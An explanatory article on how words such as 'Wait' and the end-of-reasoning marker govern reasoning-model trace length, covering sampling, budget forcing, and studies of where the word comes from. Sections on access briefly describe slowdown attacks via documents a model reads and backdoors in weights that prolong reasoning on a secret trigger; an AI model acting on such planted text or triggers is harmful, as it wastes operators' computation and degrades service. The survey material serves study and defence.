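# Control of AI reasoning by single words such as "Wait", and the attacks that exploit it

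## How a reasoning model decides to continue or stop

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace may run from a few hundred words for a school sum to many thousands for a competition problem, and the companies that serve these models often hide it from users. OpenAI's o1 made the approach popular in 2024, and open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 followed in 2025. Reflection words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" recur in the traces, usually where the model re-checks a step or changes its approach. These words and the end marker, a special symbol that closes the trace and starts the answer, strongly affect how long the reasoning lasts. People who run the models use this effect to control cost and accuracy, while attackers use it to waste computation or cut reasoning short.

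### Tokens, logits and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary: a short word, a piece of a longer one, a punctuation mark. It produces them one at a time. At each position the network processes all the text so far and computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The decoding software, ordinary code outside the network, turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, write the conversion in its standard form, the softmax:

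$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(z_a/T)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b/T)}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which concentrates the draw on the top tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, since the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the gap between their logits divided by $T$. Because the probabilities must sum to one, lowering one token's logit raises the probabilities of all the others.

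### The end marker is one more token

A reasoning model's prompt ends with an opening marker. *AdaptThink* (2025) writes what follows as a single sequence: the tokens of the trace, the end marker, and the tokens of the answer. The same sampling loop generates the whole sequence, and no part of that loop checks whether the problem is solved. The end marker is a token in the vocabulary, like "So" and "the", and has a logit at every position. Reasoning ends when the loop samples it. Text generators stopped in much the same way before reasoning models existed, by producing the end-of-sequence token that *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes.

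Suppose a model has just written a full stop, the temperature is 1, and only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next. The end marker has a logit of 2, "Wait" has 1 and "So" has 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the trace ends here about two times in three. If the operator bans the end marker by setting its logit to minus infinity, the total falls to 3.72 and the probability of "Wait" rises to about 0.73, even though the logit of "Wait" is still 1.

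| Token | Logit | Unaltered | End marker banned | "Wait" banned | "Wait" raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End marker | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| "Wait" | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.47 |
| "So" | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The last two columns show that banning "Wait" makes the model more likely to stop, while raising the word's logit by one point makes re-checking as likely as stopping.

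The choice between stopping and continuing can be close in real models. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, observed that after the end of a sentence the end marker is often among the ten likeliest tokens, but "wait", "or" or "but" tends to score higher. Slightly raising the end marker's score can then end the reasoning. Song and colleagues end the trace at a sentence boundary whenever the best other token is no more than about 1.1 times as likely as the end marker. They prove that under greedy decoding this rule is equivalent to adding a constant to the end marker's logit at those boundaries. Across four Qwen3 models, it removed between 8% and 27% of the reasoning tokens on mathematics and science questions. Average accuracy held steady on three of the models and fell by four points on the other.

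*Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) provides the best evidence that changing the end marker's probability is enough to control when a model stops. The researchers cut each recorded trace at up to 40 places, prompted the model for an answer at every cut, and marked the point after which the answer no longer changed. They then trained the model to give the end marker a low probability before that point and a high probability after it, with a penalty that kept the model's other predictions close to the original. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average response of the small model Qwen3-4B shrank from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Liu and Wang instead use a separate small network that reads the model's internal activations and interrupts it. When Brown and colleagues trained such a controller on the same labels, it was 3.9 points less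 accurate than their method and used 4,038 tokens.

The same experiments tested whether a model was more likely to stop once its answer had settled on the correct value, by comparing settled and unsettled points at equal lengths in recorded traces. The original model's end-marker probability was higher at the settled point only 51% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with at least 81% after training. Yet 88% of the original model's traces contained a correct answer that no later check overturned, and that answer typically first appeared about a fifth of the way through. Most of what followed was overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer.

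Trace length depends on more than chance in sampling. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the number of reasoning tokens from a model's activations on the question alone, before it had written a word. Their predictions correlated with the true counts at 0.84. They also found a direction in the activations that lengthens traces when added and shortens them when subtracted. They interpret this as planning, but a more modest interpretation is that the activations reflect how hard the question looks, and harder questions get longer traces. Under either interpretation, the signal has to act through the sampling loop. Sheng and colleagues show that it does, since subtracting the direction raised the end marker's logit and affected that token far more than randomly chosen ones.

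Inserting the end marker can have a different effect from letting the model sample it. The marker works only because training has made answer-like text probable after it, and that training mostly used markers at the end of finished traces. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker partway through traces at points chosen by two early-stopping methods. QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model, kept reasoning where its answer should have been and later produced a second end marker in 34% of cases with one method and 23% with the other. Qwen3-14B did so in under 3%. The team compared inserted markers with sampled ones on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the sampled markers never led to a second one.

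### A simple model of length

We can divide a trace into steps, each running to the next place where the model has a real chance of producing the end marker, such as the end of a sentence or paragraph. If every step ends the trace with the same probability $p$, whatever came before, the expected number of steps is $E = 1/p$. This follows from $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, because the trace always takes one step and, with probability $1-p$, continues for an average of $E$ more. *ARES* (2025) uses the same geometric stopping rule in its analysis of response length.

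The average trace lasts 5 steps when $p$ is 0.2 and 50 steps when $p$ is 0.02. At a temperature of 1, lowering $p$ from 0.2 to 0.02 takes a drop of about 2.5 in the end marker's logit, only a little more than the gap between the end marker and "So" in the example above. Both the savings and the attacks rely on this effect, in which a modest change to a logit changes the trace's length by a large factor when stopping is already improbable at each step.

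The model also predicts a skewed distribution of trace lengths. At $p = 0.02$, half of all traces end within 35 steps, but about 13% run past 100. Real trace lengths have the same general distribution. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the largest Qwen3 model used 1,000 to 2,000 reasoning tokens on most medical questions and more than 10,000 on some.

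A constant chance $p$ of stopping is an idealisation, because real steps are not independent. *Fuel Gauge* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the length of a trace as the time until a terminating token first arrives, but in its general formula the chance of stopping at each position depends on all the text before it, so computing the expected length requires sampling traces. Results in *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) show that a constant $p$ can fit poorly. The study ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, under different limits on total output. Only 1.4% of responses finished within 256 tokens, so a constant $p$ would predict that about 2.8% finished within 512, but 37.4% did. The stopping rate therefore rose steeply once the model had done some work. The mix of easy and hard problems cannot explain this rise, because the easy ones would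 finish first and leave the slow ones, making the stopping rate fall over time.

Reflection words may also break the independence. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a linear predictor to estimate the number of remaining tokens from a model's activations. The estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at 55 occurrences of "Wait" in Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K problems, and fell by about one token at comparable positions without the word. If the estimate is right, a "Wait" adds the step it opens and also makes the next several steps less likely to be the last. However, the experiment does not rule out that the predictor simply learned to react to the word itself.

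### Who can change what

The operator, meaning whoever runs the decoding, has the most direct access short of retraining. Any operator, from a large company to a hobbyist with downloaded weights, can change any logit before a token is sampled, or skip sampling and write a chosen token into the trace. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did both in *s1*, using a technique they named budget forcing. It stops the reasoning by inserting the end marker at a token limit, or extends it by blocking the marker and appending "Wait".

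Customers who use a model through a provider's programming interface (an API) control the prompt and whatever settings the provider offers, typically an output limit and sometimes a level of reasoning effort. An output limit is blunter than changing a logit because it cuts the text off without changing any probabilities. Customers can also ask the model to be brief. Muennighoff and colleagues tested prompts that stated a token limit, stated a number of steps, or asked the model to think for a short or long time, and found that budget forcing gave firmer control. This is unsurprising, since a model may not follow a request, but any token already in its text is part of what it continues from.

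Someone who controls only a document the model reads, such as a web page or an email, can still influence when the model stops reasoning. Every input token feeds into the computation of every later logit, so the document's text can make the end marker less likely. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists slowdown attacks that use retrieved or searched material to make a model spend far more reasoning tokens than a task needs.

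The publisher of a model's weights can change everything the network computes, including the logits it produces for any given input. One training run of Brown and colleagues' method took 56 minutes on a single data-centre processor. The resulting model runs on unmodified decoding software, so an operator who inspected only that software would find no sign of the change. A malicious publisher can also alter a model through its weights. Zhang and colleagues list several backdoors that prolong reasoning. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in the weights that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

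### Accuracy, trace length and amplification

Accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's final answer is correct, normally with one attempt per problem. Some responses reach the token limit before they contain an answer. Brown and colleagues count these as wrong when measuring "natural accuracy", and prompt the model for an answer before scoring when measuring "forced accuracy". The choice of measure can reverse a result. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, their training raised Qwen3-4B's natural accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.9% to 94.4%, because more responses finished in time, but lowered its forced accuracy from 95.2% to 94.7%.

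Trace length is the number of tokens between the opening marker and the end marker, though some experiments count the whole response. A few very long traces usually pull the mean above the median, and a method can change one while barely changing the other. Token count is also an imperfect measure of time. When Brown and colleagues sent their shortened model one problem at a time, the median time per problem fell from 13.3 seconds to 7.7, but total time fell by only 7% when they processed 32 problems together.

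Amplification is the number of reasoning tokens under attack divided by the number without it, so an attack that turns a 500-token trace into a 5,000-token one has an amplification of 10. A single pair of runs is weak evidence of amplification. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 and models distilled from it may give a short trace on one run and a long one on the next for the same problem, while Qwen3 and QwQ are steadier. The token limit also caps the ratio. Qwen3-4B averages 4,829 tokens per response on MATH-500 and 2,053 on the easier GSM8K, so under a limit of 16,384 tokens, average amplification cannot exceed roughly 3.4 on MATH-500 or 8 on GSM8K. High figures therefore tend to come from easy questions and generous limits. The ratio also does not distinguish a model that reasons at needless length and then answers from one that falls into a loop and never answers.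 Zhang and colleagues base their classification on this difference.

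## Where "Wait" comes from and what it marks

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that had apparently begun to write "wait" without anyone teaching it to. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. The model attempted each question 16 times, software scored the attempts, and each update made the better ones more likely. The score depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required layout of a trace and then an answer, so nothing in it rewarded re-checking. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, responses grew longer, and at one point in training the model suddenly began to use "wait" more often during re-checks. In one trace it interrupted an algebra problem with "Wait,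 wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and restarted the derivation.

DeepSeek-AI called this the model's "aha moment" and took it as a sign that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop its own strategies. *SRPO* (2025) reports a similar trend in another training run, with little checking at first and more later, although the words it counts include "but" and "maybe", which are also common in text that involves no re-checking. The frequency of "Wait" roughly measures a skill the model has acquired if DeepSeek's account is right, but it may reflect little more than the text the model learned from if the model already used the word before this training.

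### The dispute over the "aha moment"

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero, on 500 competition problems with R1-Zero's prompt template. The base model produced a fair number of self-reflections before any reinforcement learning, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again". R1-Zero produced more of them on the same problems, but more self-reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

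They also offered a duller explanation for part of the growth in length. DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ responses to each question and compares each response's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The form of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analysed also divides each response's contribution to the objective by its length, so a wrong response of 8,000 tokens gets a quarter of the per-token penalty of an equally wrong one of 2,000 tokens. As a result, wrong responses tend to get longer. Longer responses contain more of every word, so a rising count of "wait" per response is weak evidence of a new skill.

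Self-correction can also develop without the word "Wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model showed complex self-correction but never adopted the "Wait, wait" phrasing.

### Which stage of training supplies the word

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) followed the word "wait" through a model's whole training history, which none of the work above did. It counted "wait", in every spelling, in 120 models' answers to MATH-500 problems and expressed the count as a rate per 1,000 generated tokens. It treated a rate below 0.05 as near absence.

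The main comparison covers 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model lacking the word "wait". The nine base models come from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. In one of those 17, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the model wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its low starting score partly reflects the prompt template. Other reflection words did not replace "wait". In the team's own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" remained negligible, and nearly all sentences that opened with a contrast began with "however".

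The researchers counted a released model only if it reached at least half its published accuracy in their tests and hit the length limit in fewer than 20% of its responses. They added this rule after some models scored far below their published figures. Without the rule, the count is 22 of 23, so the result does not depend on it.

The exception is Qwen3-4B-Base trained with General-Reasoner, a reinforcement-learning recipe. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open a sentence that corrected an earlier one. The trained model also wrote it under other sampling settings, so the choice of settings doesn't explain the result. Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was latent in the base model because Alibaba had raised the share of reasoning and synthetic data late in Qwen3's pretraining. This is still a guess,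 because nobody outside the company knows whether the data included reasoning traces, and the larger Qwen3-14B-Base stayed just under the threshold after training with the same recipe.

Models pick up the word far more reliably from training data. Of 14 models that developers fine-tuned on reasoning traces, starting from base models that did not use "wait", 13 began using it. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. The change can be dated more closely in OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released saved copies from each stage of training. OLMo-3 used "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout pretraining, and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later phase whose data included reasoning traces. Annotators examined 27 occurrences from this later stage and judged only 15 to be reflective.

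| Model | Training step | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning on a base | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on a base | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner, Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning on a base | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
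| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning on a base | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The last row shows that reinforcement learning can change how often a model uses a word it already produces, and in what form. In OLMo-3's RL-Zero run, which skipped fine-tuning, the rate peaked at 17.0 before settling lower. The share of occurrences written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, chains such as "Wait, wait" became more common, and the sentences the word opened shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem that the model solved at all three stages examined, with traces of roughly similar length, the count rose from 10 to 16 to 36. The early uses questioned a result, while some of the late ones restated a value that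 was already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

The increase depends on the training recipe. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the released run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. The rate also depends on sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, the final RL-Zero model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens. Comparing two models' rates therefore means little unless both were sampled with the same settings.

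The comparisons between released models are observational, since the models differ in much besides their exposure to "wait". Nobody has trained OLMo-3 both with and without the traces. The team ran one controlled experiment, in which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait," and then applied reinforcement learning. They had predicted that the word would spread. After fine-tuning, it appeared 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, but after 400 steps of reinforcement learning it did not appear in a sample of 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

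Nearly half the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so reinforcement learning might have removed the word only by removing long responses. In a repeat with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the word disappeared to almost the same extent among responses that finished. The results therefore support the claim that, at least in this small model, training on traces can cause the word to appear and reinforcement learning can remove it while accuracy improves.

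As with OLMo-3, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model probably already wrote "wait", and training made the word much more common. But the 18 runs only covered models of up to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3-Base has 685 billion, so the runs can't rule out that reinforcement learning does more at that scale.

### "Wait" as an error alarm

A model could inherit a word and still use it informatively. To test this, Kou and colleagues took a sequence of correct steps from a solution and made a copy containing one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and the researchers recorded whether a reflection word appeared within two sentences. The hit rate $HR$ is the share of continuations with such a word after an error, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share after correct steps. Two standard measures from signal detection theory combine them:

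$$d' = z(HR) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(HR) + z(FA)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero when the word is equally likely with and without an error, and grows as the two rates separate. The criterion, $c$, measures how readily the word appears at all: it is high when the word is rare in both cases and negative when it is common in both. The results for "wait" alone in OLMo-3's RL-Zero run were:

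| Stage | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

"Wait" became a better detector of errors, but it also appeared more often after correct steps. The researchers had predicted that heavy use would weaken its link to errors, as frequent words in human languages often lose their meaning. The same happened for all reflection words together, where sensitivity ($d'$) rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and the criterion ($c$) fell from 0.11 to −0.24.

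"Wait" can be more likely after an error than after a correct step and still follow correct steps most of the time. If one step in ten contains an error, then at the rates after reinforcement learning, 7.4% of all steps would be errors followed by "wait" and 22.9% would be correct steps followed by it. About three in four occurrences would therefore be false alarms. At the base model's rates, about four in five would be. "Wait" is thus a reason to check the preceding step, but not a sign that the step is probably wrong.

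Because the researchers planted the errors, the test shows that an error makes "Wait" more likely, but not whether the word then helps to repair the error. The test covers only simple arithmetic slips. The change during training was specific to the recipe. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1 Think, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, $c$ for all reflection words rose slightly, from −0.20 to −0.05, and $d'$ barely changed.

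### The internal state before the word

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked inside an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, just before it wrote "wait". They trained a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of two related models, here the reasoning model and its base, as combinations of 32,768 shared features. Only a few features are active at any one token. They then estimated how much each feature $j$ contributed to the probability of "wait":

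$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j = 0)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the combined probability of all spellings of "wait" after the text $x$, and the second term is the same probability with the feature switched off. Computing this for every feature would take tens of thousands of runs per text, so the team approximated it from gradients and averaged the results over 620 traces, each cut just before the first "wait". They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

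The promoting features were mostly active during backtracking, on tokens such as "wait" and "But". The suppressing features were more varied. One was active on the full stop at the end of a reasoning sequence and another on final answers, which fits the competition between stopping and re-checking at the end of a sentence. Others were active where the model restarted its work.

To test whether the features have any effect, the team added or subtracted them while the model tried to solve one problem, which was to find three primes that sum to 100. Adding features that promote "wait" often produced loops of "WaitWait", and subtracting them removed the word. Adding features that suppress "wait" delayed its next appearance and also changed the reasoning in other ways. One sent the model back to its initial approach, and another made it repeat "I don't know".

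In a further test on 100 MATH-500 problems, the unaltered model scored 81%. Adding any of three suppressing features during the first 100 tokens left accuracy between 79% and 84% but lengthened the median response by 21% to 39%. A promoting feature cut accuracy to 61% and lengthened responses by 45%. Features that make "wait" less likely can therefore still lengthen a response, so the word is not a simple control on length.

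Because these are interventions, they support a causal role for the internal features, at least in one model, but they are much weaker evidence of one for the printed word. The same internal state may both raise the probability of "Wait" and lead to the re-check that follows, in which case the word would accompany the re-check without causing it.

### Before and after the answer settles

The text after "wait" depends on where the word falls in the trace. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, cut traces at successive points, as Brown and colleagues did, and computed the probability of the correct answer at each cut. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability typically jumped instead of climbing steadily. They located the jump where the average over the next four measurements most exceeded the average over the previous four. They called each "wait" before the jump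 a rethink and each one after it a recall. A typical rethink begins "Wait, but actually" and explores an alternative, while a typical recall begins "Wait, but let me double-check" and goes over a result the model already has.

The team compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, fine-tuned on about 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were about four times as likely to precede a large rise in the probability of the correct answer. A thousand traces seem to be enough to teach a model to write "Wait", but not enough to teach it when writing "Wait" is useful.

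Position alone defines the two labels, so a rethink is not necessarily a change of mind. Hwang and colleagues also found that, at the start of a new paragraph, the DeepSeek model gave "Wait" an average probability of 15.4% in traces that ended correctly and 25.8% in traces that ended wrongly. They describe their analyses as correlational, and "Wait" may not have caused the errors, because a hard question can lead to both more re-checking and more mistakes.

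Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied a finer version of the cutting method to Qwen3-14B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-4-26B. They made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning and measured its confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain in confidence, $p_i - p_{i-1}$. In gpt-oss-20b, that gain was typically 4.6 times the next largest in the same trace. The gemma model often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

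The researchers then checked how often sentences before and after the answer settled contained a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. The distributions were largely similar. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common markers on both sides, and no word became consistently more or less common across all three models. A "Wait" therefore gives little indication of whether the answer has settled.

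A second experiment tested whether the text after the boundary matters. The team altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 problems and asked the model for a new answer. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and discarded the rest of the trace, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%. With 50% of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

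This is causal evidence that the earlier text has most of the influence on the answer, but the two conditions are not symmetrical, since corrupting only the later text leaves the decisive reasoning intact for the model to read. Heavy corruption of the later text still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The sample excludes questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text might serve purposes that a forced answer cannot reveal, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

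### Why counting "Wait" is a poor measure of reconsideration

Researchers often count reflection words because it is easy. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) defends the practice, reporting that "wait" made up about 97.2% of the reflections it detected in DeepSeek-R1's output and calling the word a reliable indicator. But the detector was a list of words that included "wait", so the figure shows that "wait" is by far the most common item on the list, not how many of its uses involved any reconsideration.

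As a measure of self-correction, a count of "Wait" wrongly includes re-checks of settled answers and restatements of correct values, and it misses self-correction phrased differently. In *Aha-Flow Distillation*, Wang and Peng (2026) had a language model rewrite traces to replace "Wait" and similar words with phrases such as "I'm checking", with instructions to keep every calculation, dead end and correction in order. If the rewriting model complied, the count of "Wait" would fall sharply while the amount of reconsideration stayed the same.

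Having a second language model label the revisions is risky. Kou and colleagues had annotators label 60 sentences from early and late in OLMo-3's RL-Zero run, without knowing which were which. By the human labels, the estimated share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one automated judge's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, although a second judge followed the human labels closely. The disagreement about direction is serious, even though the sample is small and the human estimate imprecise.

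The cutting method is a more direct measure because it shows whether the answer changes. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, Scalena and colleagues found many cases where the model was confident in one answer before switching to another, so genuine reconsideration does happen. Those traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. The method's drawback is that it needs an extra run of the model for every sentence.

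### Does the word itself cause a re-check?

The direct test of whether "Wait," causes revisions is to insert it where the model would not have written it. Kou and colleagues inserted it after correct steps in OLMo-3's traces, and inserted the neutral "Next," at the same points for comparison. According to an automated judge, the base model revised the correct step in 11.7% of continuations after "Wait," and 5.0% after "Next,". After reinforcement learning, the rates rose to 20.8% and 5.5%. At face value, these results show that the word causes revisions and that training strengthens the effect.

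The measurement behind those figures is poor, however. The judge caught only 26.8% of the revisions that annotators identified in 40 of the continuations. A simpler automatic check for changed numerical values showed no difference between "Wait," and "Next,", but inspection confirmed only 5 of 50 changes it flagged. The researchers call the result inconclusive. Kou and colleagues note that experiments that banned the word also gave conflicting results, with a loss of accuracy in one and little loss in another.

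## Budget forcing and token limits

An operator can keep a model reasoning by inserting "Wait", although it remains unclear how often the word causes a revision. Muennighoff and colleagues used it this way in January 2025 as one part of budget forcing. The other part inserts the marker that ends the reasoning when the model reaches a token limit, and commercial software for running open models now offers this as a feature.

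### The algorithm in both directions

To cap a trace, the decoding software follows these steps:

1. Count the tokens generated since the opening marker.
2. If the model samples the end marker before the count reaches the limit, let the answer follow as usual.
3. If the count reaches the limit first, append the end marker and, optionally, the cue "Final Answer:".
4. Resume sampling, so that the model writes an answer from its unfinished reasoning.

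To extend a trace, the software overrides the end marker:

1. Choose how many times to override it.
2. Sample as usual until the end marker comes up as the next token.
3. Discard the marker and append "Wait" to the trace in its place.
4. Resume sampling, so that the model continues from "Wait".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the overrides run out, then let the next end marker stand.

The word in step 3 is optional. If the software only blocks the marker, the model continues with whichever other token it samples.

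Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate the extension with the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". Their model went through the word letter by letter but skipped one of the two adjacent r's, so it counted two instead of three. When the model was about to produce the end marker, the software blocked it and appended "Wait". The model then re-read the question, spelled the word out again and counted three. Its final answer included the explanation that the first count was based on a quick reading.

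The appended word gave the model no information about the mistake, because the software would have added "Wait" even if the first count had been right. The model would then have re-checked a correct answer. Extending the reasoning therefore raises accuracy only if a model corrects wrong answers more often than it abandons right ones.

### The s1 experiment

The model in that example was s1-32B, built by a team looking for the simplest way to make accuracy rise with longer reasoning. The team collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. After discarding faulty items and most questions that Qwen2.5 models could already solve, they selected 1,000 that covered 50 subject areas and tended to have long traces. An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the selected solutions correct, which the team accepted because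 they wanted examples of a reasoning process. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre processors.

To compare budget forcing with other ways of controlling length, the team ran each method at several settings and computed three quantities:

$$\text{Control} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_{\min} \le a_i \le a_{\max})$$

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{f(a_j)-f(a_i)}{a_j-a_i}$$

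$$\text{Performance} = \max_{i} f(a_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs over the whole test. The runs are numbered from shortest to longest, and run $i$ uses $a_i$ reasoning tokens and has accuracy $f(a_i)$. Control is the share of runs that stayed within their limits. Scaling is the slope of accuracy against tokens, averaged over every pair of runs. If runs of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens scored 30%, 40% and 50%, the three slopes would be 10, 5 and 6.7 points per thousand tokens, and Scaling would be their average, about 7.2. Performance is the accuracy of the best run.

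The results on AIME 2024, a competition of 30 problems, were:

| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Token limit in the prompt, plus budget forcing | 100% | 13 | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Step limit in the prompt, plus budget forcing | 100% | 6 | 36.7% |
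| Prompt to think for a short or long time | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Resampling until the response is short enough | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

Budget forcing is guaranteed to score 100% on control because the software itself ends the trace. Prompting with a token limit failed because the model could not reliably count its own tokens, even after training to do so. Prompting with a step limit failed because the model wrote either a few long steps or many short ones, so the total length hardly changed. Asking for short or long thinking gave the steepest slope in the table, but that slope comes from a single pair of runs.

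Resampling also respects any limit, but it takes a lot of computation. The software generates complete responses until one is short enough, which took an average of 655 tries per problem at a limit of 3,500 tokens. The method's accuracy fell as the limit rose. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model tends to give short responses when it is on the right track from the start, and long ones when it makes mistakes and backtracks. If so, a short trace is often a sign that the reasoning went well, and cutting a long trace short will not produce the same success.

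The team also tested whether the choice of word matters, by overriding the end marker twice and appending different strings. GPQA Diamond, the third test, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Appended text | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
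| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Blocking the marker without adding a word led to 14 fewer correct answers on MATH-500 and about five fewer on GPQA Diamond, so some reflection word seems better than none. There is little evidence for "Wait" in particular, since it tied with "Hmm" on two tests and beat it by one problem on the third.

Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% without overrides to 56.7% with more of them, or from 15 problems solved to 17. It levelled off at about six overrides, and overriding the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. A score near 50% on a test this small has a standard error of about nine points, which is more than the whole gain. When the team compared two training sets whose models differed by one AIME problem, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points.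 Taking the best of several runs also favours lucky ones. Fine-tuning contributed far more than budget forcing, since the original Qwen model had solved only eight of the 30 problems.

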